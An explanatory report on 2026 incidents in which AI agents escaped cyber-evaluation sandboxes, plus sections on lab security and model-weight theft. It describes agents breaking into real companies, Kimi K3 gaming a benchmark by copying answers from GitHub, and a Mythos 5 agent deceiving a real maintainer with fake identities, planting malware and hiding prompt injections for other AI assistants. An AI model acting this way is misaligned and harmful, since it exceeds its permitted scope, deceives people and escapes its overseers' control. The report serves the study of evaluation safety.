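Google confirmed on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story, that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. The fictional company in this test also had the same name as a real one. Sabin reports that Gemini guessed passwords to get into one protected system and entered the other two with credentials it had found in a public repository. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model retrieved no information. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that the same security issues caused this case and those at the other labs.

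Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Even this rate is a problem because evaluators run so many simulations. If each run had an independent one in 10,000 chance of an incident, 10,000 runs would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. The risk was also uneven. Four of Anthropic's seven runs came from a single evaluation and hit the same company, so the risk in that evaluation was probably far above the average.

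### Kimi K3 and the answers on GitHub

An agent that finds an open internet connection during a test may use it to look up the answer rather than to attack someone. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity startup Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had looked up an answer this way.

Frontier was testing Kimi K3's skill at defensive security tasks. Its sandbox blocked most of the web but allowed connections to a short list of sites meant for installing and updating software packages. Paganini (2026) explains in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* that the list included GitHub. Kimi examined its network connection, found it could reach GitHub, copied the benchmark's official repository and read the solution there. Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing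 Sandbox Gap* that Frontier's researchers called this specification gaming, a term that overlaps with reward hacking.

Kimi did not attack any outside system, but its score on the task was worthless as a measure of skill. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports Frontier's warning that any capable model with command-line access will look for similar leaks. A high score on a benchmark with public solutions may therefore show only that the model could reach the solutions.

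Frontier ran the test itself, using UK AISI's Inspect software, but news reports gave different impressions of whose sandbox it was. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) described it as a testing environment that AISI had developed.

AISI and Frontier disagreed publicly about who was at fault. AISI called Frontier's claims about the sandbox "inaccurate and irresponsible". It said users are responsible for configuring Inspect and that it has published detailed guidance on doing so. Frontier said it had not intentionally enabled internet access. It also said it had used Inspect's default configuration, according to 衡宇 (2026), in *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*.

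These statements are compatible. AISI built the framework, and Frontier determined how this test was configured, even if it only accepted the default settings. If those settings allowed connections to GitHub, it is reasonable to ask whether AISI should have chosen a stricter default. But AISI could not know which benchmark each user would run or where that benchmark's solutions were, while Frontier knew which benchmark it was running and could have checked the connections before starting. Frontier was therefore responsible for verifying that this test was isolated.

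Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, acknowledged the leak but argued that Kimi's use of it showed a lack of internal guardrails, in contrast to other advanced models. That contrast is hard to assess because models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had done far more harm after getting online, though in tests with safeguards lowered. A fair comparison would test all the models in the same sandbox with the same instructions.

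The harm in these cases depended less on how the agent got out than on what it found and whether it stopped. The answers Kimi needed were on a public website, so it didn't need to break into anything. The agents in Irregular's tests were looking for flags that existed only inside the simulation, so they could not have found one on the internet.

| Developer and model | Evaluator | Route out | Reported harm |
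|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic and Irregular | Open connection; target shared a real company's name | Theft of credentials, access to several hundred rows of production data, deletion of records |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic and Irregular | Open connection, which the model reached with credentials from the exercise | Malicious package ran on 15 systems; entry into a security vendor's database |
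| Anthropic, internal research model | Anthropic and Irregular | Open connection | Scan of about 9,000 targets; entry into one company's application |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic and Irregular | Open connection | Entry into third parties' systems |
| OpenAI, model not specified | Irregular | Open connection; target shared a real domain's name | Entry into one website; no known impact beyond its data |
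| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | Open connection | Exploitation of a flaw in a third-party service |
| Google, Gemini | Irregular | Open connection; target shared a real company's name | Entry into three companies' systems; reportedly no information retrieved |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | Frontier Security | GitHub on the list of permitted sites | Invalid test result; no attack on an outside system |

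## What happened when a government tester allowed internet access?

Unlike Irregular's customers, who believed that their tests were offline, the UK's AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of the agents used it to act against real people and organisations. No agent broke out of its virtual machine, and AISI says that none tried to and that none attacked the institute's own systems.

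### The test and its results

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In this evaluation, it ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new range with an existing one. It allowed the agents internet access so that they would work under conditions like those of a capable human attacker, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

The prompt told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts, compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems that were out of scope. It did not explain what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

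AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would do so elsewhere, partly because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. The messages included instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, which later agents found and used. OpenAI's agents had shared notes in a similar way, but on an internal service.

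### An attack on an open-source project

Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It searched GitHub for keywords related to the exercise and found a project that it apparently mistook for part of the test. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the project as myNetwork. The agent decided on a supply-chain attack, which means attacking a target by tampering with software it relies on. It submitted a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code) that looked like a fix for a crash but contained malware.

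One of the project's two maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had to approve the request. The agent researched them, created false identities and used these to email both. It also tried to recruit other AI systems. It hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report, a technique called prompt injection, and posted a fake automated message to tell the next AI agent that the change already had approval.

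Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned that the change contained malware. The agent denied this, then used a second account to claim that someone else had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It planned to post this comment a few minutes after its denial so the two would look independent, according to a summary of its reasoning that Willison (2026) reproduces from AISI's technical report. The agent also replaced the malicious code with a new version while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The maintainer refused the change.

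Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, the technical report calls this the first time AISI had seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person. The agent may not have understood that the person was real. At one point it reasoned that GitHub was "genuinely real", but it still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

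AISI found no real-world harm from the attack, and no malicious code reached the project's users. But the attack did affect strangers. The maintainer and Demir had to deal with a dishonest contributor, and a member of the public who tested the suspicious code in an isolated environment briefly gave the agent access to that environment. AISI acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped by human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

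This incident is unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developers' models, because Demir encountered the attack before AISI had disclosed anything. Some commentators had raised that possibility about the recent incidents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. In the first, it used a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public, and it registered accounts with outside network services. In the second, it made a server in its own environment reachable from the internet, with attack code intended for software on the range. The server did not work as planned, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it. OpenAI points out that the model did not need either action to complete the task.

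### Why the agents went out of scope

AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards, the internet access and the lack of an explicit statement of what the agents must not do online, according to Pinsent Masons. In its own post, AISI groups the causes differently and adds the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task and the lack of monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

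All 122 runs had open internet access and disabled classifiers, and 112 stayed within scope. These conditions made the incident possible, but they do not explain why an agent would attack a stranger's project.

The difficulty of the task explains more of the behaviour. AISI had misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go out of scope to solve the challenge. As with ExploitGym's unsolvable tasks, an agent that sees no legitimate way to succeed has a reason to look for an illegitimate one. But the agent also went out of scope in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so a correct prompt would not have prevented every case.

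The missing instructions about the internet look like the easiest problem to fix. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told not to misuse the internet or deceive people. But the prompt did give the agents a scope, which did not include a stranger's software project. A human security tester with the same instructions would be expected to ask before attacking such a project.

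In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested how far clearer information would have helped. They restarted Mythos 5 from the point just before it submitted the malicious change, using simulated responses instead of a real internet connection. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model resumed from, adding statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the evaluation. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample.

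The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. This made a large difference, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). The prohibition might work better in the prompt, where testers normally put such instructions and where a model may give them more weight. Even so, a failure rate near 12% would be far too high for a test that an evaluator runs dozens of times with open internet access.

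### The developers' responses

OpenAI responded on 4 August, the day AISI disclosed the incident. It promised to review how it works with outside testers, including how it agrees on the scope of a test and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also promised to set expectations for isolation, monitoring and when to stop a test. AISI could switch off the classifiers only because developers trusted it with that ability, so those developers could already have set conditions on how it tested their models.

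Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic first called for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. On 31 August, Anthropic attributed both this incident and the ones in Irregular's tests to a failure of operational security and two problems with the models' alignment. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to the conclusion that an action it is already inclined to take is acceptable. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its models' behaviour.

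### What open access adds to a measurement

A test without internet access may underestimate what a model can do, because real attackers download tools, read documentation and look up newly published vulnerabilities. The argument for switching off safeguards is similar. AISI says open internet access has been common practice in frontier evaluations.

This is a good argument for giving agents tools and information, but neither requires the ability to create accounts, send emails or upload files. AISI's agents needed to download tools, but AISI gave them much broader access. An evaluator could measure what the broader access adds by running the same range with open access and with downloads only, then comparing the scores.

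Internet access can also make a measurement worse. An agent that spends hours on a stranger's software project reveals little about how well it can attack the range. Agents that reuse what other agents left on public websites don't produce independent results. GPT-5.6 Sol's use of another developer's token shows that this can happen even between models from different companies, which is a problem for an evaluation meant to compare them.

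Open access was arguably useful because it revealed the deception. AISI describes this as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, and evidence from a real website is harder to dismiss than evidence from a simulation. But AISI had not designed the test to find out whether agents would deceive strangers, and the strangers had not agreed to take part. If AISI had proposed such an experiment in advance, running it on an unsuspecting maintainer would have been hard to justify.

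Willison was most surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and he considered the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the classifiers were also off. AISI isolated the agents from its own systems, so the virtual machines protected the institute better than they protected everyone else. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. This makes it harder to argue that such controls were impractical here, although a range meant to imitate a real attack may need more internet access than other tests do.

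### Designs between open and sealed

An evaluator can restrict agents to an approved list of destinations. In AISI's test, a suitable list could have blocked the file-transfer service and the anonymity network that the agent used. But many security tools are on GitHub, so the evaluator would also have had to block new accounts and uploads there to stop the malicious change.

Read-only access would have protected the maintainers, but it does not guarantee a valid test, since Kimi K3 found its answers just by reading a public repository. A stricter design copies selected tools and web pages into the sandbox before the run, so the agent needs no live connection. The evaluator must then guess what the agent will need, and a poor guess will make the model look weaker than it is. If the evaluator instead uses a service that fetches missing material on request, the agent may be able to get out of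 the sandbox through that service, as happened at OpenAI.

None of these designs can measure how a model would treat other people online. To measure that, an evaluator needs replicas, such as an imitation of a code-sharing site with simulated maintainers. Replicas could also remove some of the false leads that send agents to real targets. In AISI's later experiments, a machine on the range seemed to contact GitHub regularly, and Mythos 5 cited this as evidence that the real maintainer was part of the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol had looked for the same kind of connection during the incident. If every reference on a range to an outside service leads to a replica, an agent that follows such a reference stays inside the test.

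AISI has since built a test of this kind with 100 simulated scenarios. Each gives the agent a cybersecurity challenge and measures whether it attacks the software supply chain of someone unrelated to the challenge. A language model produces the responses to the agent's actions, so AISI can study the behaviour behind its July incident without the agent reaching any real system. AISI used simulations like these to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. Its report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), found that the model carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

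The main weakness of replicas is that models may recognise them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the July incident because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models partly because it more often considered that it might be in an alignment test, and models that consider this generally don't attack. A replica can therefore make a model look safer than it is, or more dangerous if the model attacks only because it correctly believes that nobody in the scenario is real.

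Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, even when the model's output describes the setting as simulated. The July incident supports this recommendation, because Mythos 5's output described real people as simulated and the model attacked them anyway. An evaluator who dismissed such behaviour in a replica as harmless role-play could misjudge what the model would do on the real internet.

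Evaluators can also make the target more realistic without giving agents more access to the outside world. After testing an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, AISI planned ranges with hardened systems, active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. In December 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a hardened simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker to find (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). A range like this can show whether a model can break into a well-protected organisation, which matters more to most potential victims than whether it can download its own tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that by October, open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

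## How do people get into AI labs' models, code and data without permission?

AI developers' models, code and data attract criminals, competitors, foreign governments and curious individuals, and most of the ways in are familiar from other technology companies. Outsiders use stolen or exposed credentials, or find storage left public. Employees take material they can access through their jobs. Suppliers and contractors lose data or give access to people the developer never approved, and authorized recipients of a model pass it on to others. Incidents often combine these routes.

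### A database without a password

In January 2025, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek was attracting worldwide attention with its R1 model, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz checked which of its systems they could reach from the internet. Within minutes they found a database that required no password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories, API keys (credentials that let a program use a service) and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Anyone who connected had full control of the database and could have changed or deleted data as well as read it.

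Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. The log entries dated from 6 January, and Fortune (2025) reported that Wiz announced the discovery on 29 January. These dates do not establish how long the database was open, since DeepSeek could have exposed it after the logging began or deleted older entries. It is also unclear whether anyone found it before Wiz, but Wiz's researchers found it in minutes, so others could have found it easily too. Anyone who had copied the API keys in the logs could still have used them after the database was closed, unless DeepSeek also revoked them.

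Wiz concluded that the real dangers in AI often come from basic mistakes like this one rather than from futuristic threats. Wiz sells cloud security, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but most of the cases below support it. Since July 2026, though, the two kinds of danger look harder to separate, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face also relied on credentials that people had left in public.

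### Unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks, only to a limited number of companies. A few members of a private online forum started using it the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this on 21 April, citing an anonymous source and documentation that Bloomberg had seen.

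One member of the unauthorized group that accessed Anthropic's Mythos model had evaluated the company's models as a contractor and already had permission to use some of them. The group guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. Details of that format had been exposed in a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup that works with several leading developers, according to the Bloomberg passages in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*.

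If this account is right, the contractor's credential was genuine, so nobody needed to steal a password. Authentication worked, but authorisation failed because the credential opened a model the contractor had no permission to use. Keeping the model's location secret was no substitute for checking which accounts could use it. The source said the group could also reach many other unreleased Anthropic models, which suggests the problem went beyond one forgotten setting.

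The group reportedly tried to escape Anthropic's notice by avoiding prompts about hacking and asking the model for things like simple websites. A monitor that looks for dangerous requests would not have flagged these, so to catch the group, Anthropic would have had to notice who was using the model, or from where. The group had used the model regularly since its release and still had access at the time of Bloomberg's report, according to Fortune (2026).

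Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. This is reassuring about Anthropic's code and customer data, but not about its limits on who could use the model, because the unauthorised users could use it without touching the core systems. The claim that they did no harm is weak evidence because it comes from Bloomberg's source, who appears to have been the contractor whose access they used.

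### Losses through suppliers

Some suppliers have no access to a lab's models but still hold data about the people who use them. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to record how visitors used its website for developers. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel learned that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. It gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI disclosed the incident the next day in *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The data could include names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, but not chats, passwords, API keys or payment details.

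OpenAI stressed that this was not a breach of its own systems. That is accurate about where the attacker got in, but OpenAI had chosen to use Mixpanel on its site, and many of its users had probably never heard of Mixpanel. An analytics service can usually count visits and clicks without receiving names or email addresses. OpenAI could have limited the damage in advance by sending Mixpanel less data.

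The main risk to users was phishing, since a criminal who knows that someone has an OpenAI developer account can write a more convincing fake message. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it was raising its security requirements for all suppliers. Its original post mentioned only users of the API, the service that lets other companies' software call OpenAI's models. OpenAI corrected this in December, saying that a limited number of ChatGPT users were also affected. It says it had notified them at the same time as everyone else.

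Software suppliers create a different risk, because their code may run inside the developer's own systems. In 2026 attackers tampered with TanStack, a family of open-source packages for building websites, and the attack affected OpenAI's signing keys for its Windows, macOS, iOS and Android apps. These keys let a device confirm who made an app, so someone who had them might have been able to pass off malware as an official OpenAI app. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had done so and said customers' passwords and API keys were unaffected. It began re-signing all its apps and gave Mac users until 12 June to update. Mythos 5 attempted the same kind of attack during AISI's test in July.

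### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article. The article does not explain how the hacker got in.

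OpenAI's executives told employees about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion more than a year later, when the newspaper reported it based on accounts from two anonymous sources.

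Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired Aschenbrenner for what it said was leaking other information. Aschenbrenner called the dismissal politically motivated. An OpenAI spokesperson said that raising security concerns had not led to it.

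Employees' discussions can reveal how to build the next model, and they are harder to protect than a finished one. According to a later report on algorithmic insights from RAND, a US research organisation, a company can keep its models in one secure place, but technical know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Restricting access to a forum like OpenAI's also makes it harder for researchers to build on their colleagues' ideas.

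### An engineer who took Google's designs

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had legitimate access to the company's network and, between about May 2022 and April 2023, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that coordinates thousands of chips in a supercomputer, and a network card that connects them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

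During those months, Ding was also negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and then began setting up an AI company in China. He told potential investors that one could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to a personal computer and resigned less than two weeks later.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. The US State Department has sanctioned Ding's business network (MLex, *Former Google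 engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This helped Ding on the espionage charges. But if a disorganised employee could copy confidential files for almost a year, a careful one could probably have taken more. Ding may have avoided notice partly because he uploaded the files to Google's own cloud service, which could look more ordinary than uploading them to an outside server. Google was not a defendant and says it cooperated with law enforcement.

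### Why model weights are hard to protect

A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it learned during training. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. By early March someone had put them online for anyone to download. Meta could decide whom to approve, but it had no way to stop a recipient from passing on a copy.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model and a second, debatable case. It cites news reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Meta may not have lost much, because by 2024 it was sharing its models freely, believing their risks were low. A developer that restricts a model because of its hacking ability could lose much more from a leak.

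Unlike the owner of most stolen property, a developer whose weights are stolen still has them and may not notice the theft. The developer also can't cut off someone who has the weights. Anthropic could in principle do this to the unauthorised users of Mythos Preview, because they depended on a service that it or its vendor operated. Someone with the weights could also run the model without any of the developer's classifiers or monitors.

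Stealing weights also saves a thief nearly all the cost of developing a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that the computing needed to run such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

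Developers can't keep model weights locked away, because they use them for training, research and internal tools, and to answer customers' requests around the clock. Some also supply models to organisations that run them on their own computers. Researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI.

RAND says that most uses of a model's weights do not require full access to the file. Researchers can prompt the model or train it further through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. Even so, the experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access. Some thought that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to around the low tens. Others thought that such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

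The weights of a leading model can take up terabytes, so limiting outgoing traffic can slow a theft enough for defenders to detect it. Copying one terabyte takes almost 12 days at one megabyte per second, compared with less than three hours at 100 megabytes per second. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others said that they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

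### RAND's five security levels

RAND based its recommendations on interviews with about 30 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attackers that a system at that level could probably stop. Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop | Examples of added controls | Independent layers of security |
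|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls on sensitive data; least privilege; multifactor login | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals who make moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers; logs of all sensitive interactions; outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Fewer people with access; interfaces that make copying difficult; a programme to detect insider threats | Two |
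| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; integrity tests for employees | Four |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Weights stored on a completely isolated network; protection equivalent to that for top-secret material | Eight |

A company with excellent security in one area can still lose its model weights through a gap in another. For example, an attacker can avoid every control around one copy of the weights by stealing a forgotten second copy from a poorly protected server. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a company could meet that standard and still be vulnerable to someone in Ding's position.

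RAND designed the levels for weights, but they are also useful for assessing the other cases. DeepSeek's database lacked basic access control, which is an SL1 measure. If Bloomberg's account is right, Anthropic's vendor environment violated least privilege, another SL1 measure. SL2 includes a review of suppliers' security, which might have led OpenAI to send less data to Mixpanel. An attacker did not need a state's resources to exploit any of these failures.

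States may still pose a serious danger, because the known cases are only those that somebody discovered and made public, and a skilled state attacker tries to prevent both. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The known cases are therefore good evidence that basic mistakes are common, but they provide almost none about how often sophisticated theft succeeds.

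The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some believed SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* presented a first revision of a standard for data centres at that level. The standard gives developers a target, but it is not evidence that any of them has reached SL5.

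RAND's list of attackers includes people and institutions but omits the developer's own AI agents. Yet for Security Level 3 (SL3), RAND advises defenders to assume that an attacker has inside access, knows of zero-days or has studied the system longer than its developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had both inside access and zero-days. A developer that wants to protect its weights should therefore treat an agent with access to a research cluster much as it would an untrusted employee.

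### What outsiders can check

A developer that claims to have reached one of RAND's security levels is predicting which attackers would fail. An outsider can't test that prediction by using the company's products. Companies also have good reason to withhold some details of their defences, since attackers would read them too. RAND accepts this, but argues that an entirely internal process is inadequate when a theft could harm people outside the company.

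After the incidents of 2026, developers mainly told the public what they had not found. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the unauthorised users had affected its core systems, and OpenAI said it had none that anyone had misused its signing keys. Both may well be right, but a company that keeps poor logs can also truthfully say it has found no evidence. Outsiders usually can't inspect the logs, so customers had little choice but to trust the companies' own investigations.

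Outsiders could check more in some other cases. Wiz examined DeepSeek's database directly, so it did not have to rely on DeepSeek's account of what was in it. In Ding's case, a jury and a judge examined the evidence, and the judge rejected an important part of what the prosecutors said it proved.

Independent testing would be better evidence than a company's own assurance. RAND's benchmarks require outside reviews from SL2 onwards. At SL3, they require a well-funded, elite external team with access to the system's design and code. The team must also test what an insider could do. SL4 adds regular attempts to steal the weights. A developer could publish who did the testing, how much access the testers had and whether they succeeded, without describing any weakness they found.

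Outside testers can also make mistakes. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes that the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's report. Irregular later ran the tests with internet access that its customers did not expect. Testers also add accounts and computers that a developer has to protect, and the group that used Mythos Preview got in through someone who evaluated models for a contractor. Developers should give each tester access only to the systems under test and withdraw it when the work ends.

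## Why were the intrusions not noticed or stopped sooner?

About six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's staff knew that agents were reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI stopped the tests on 19 July, after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. Anthropic noticed nothing until its staff searched old records, while AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of an alert.

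### Three warnings at OpenAI

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board in the package service, and saw agents on the internet when they should not have been. OpenAI has not said whether the team tried to block the access or told the security staff. The timing mattered because OpenAI was still training new models. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, uses a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference to date the start of training for a new "highly persistent" model to 11 June. That model could read the messages earlier models had left. OpenAI describes the model that later led the attack on Hugging Face in similar terms. If someone had closed the board in May, that model might never have learned to use one.

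The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many network ports to see which services respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI has not published their reasons. They may have expected to see signs of hacking, since ExploitGym asks agents to hack. But the exercise gave agents no reason to use the package service to reach other systems. Agents had made themselves administrators of that service the evening before, and they are first confirmed to have run their own commands on it on 29 June. Stopping the run on 27 June could have prevented that. A closer look might also have revealed the new administrator accounts eight days earlier.

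Responders found those accounts on 5 July, after the service had crashed, and OpenAI believed its repairs had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. On-call staff had identified the message board in June, but the leaders of the response did not understand its significance or know that it existed.

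Resuming was more defensible than ignoring the June alert, because OpenAI had closed the known flaw. But agents that have just found one unknown flaw in a service may well find another. OpenAI's timeline also lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on 6 July, two days before agents got through. It doesn't identify who made those attempts.

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ in how much the company concedes. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says they "should have". *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) also concludes that the company missed several chances. But almost all the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI, because METR's review did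 not cover the company's investigation process.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI reports no alert between 5 July and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack on Hugging Face. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI did not suspect its own agents. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters and Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, says the companies did not communicate until around 20 July. Wolf may not have known about the customer enquiry or not have counted it.

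The alert that finally led to the shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. It concerned unusual requests involving accounts and permissions in the package service, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents did much of their damage to OpenAI's own systems. They read the stored passwords and keys at 14:43 and escaped from their container at 15:59.

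OpenAI now expects responders paged about one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity behind it unless they can show within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false. If OpenAI had applied this rule on 19 July and paged someone immediately, the runs would have stopped about two hours before the agents read the passwords and keys.

Shutting down all the models involved took even longer. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using that family of models. It later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. The company is now building a tool to stop evaluations across all its systems by type of task or agent.

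### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

Anthropic's systems had saved a transcript of every run, so the company already had records of its intrusions. But it did not search the transcripts for intrusions until OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July.

Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent to search them because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. It found three incidents, which it reported on 30 July.

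The first search missed another set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. These transcripts recorded the January intrusion. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently. The first search had depended on identifying which tests were connected to the internet, and Anthropic had already been wrong about that when it ran the tests.

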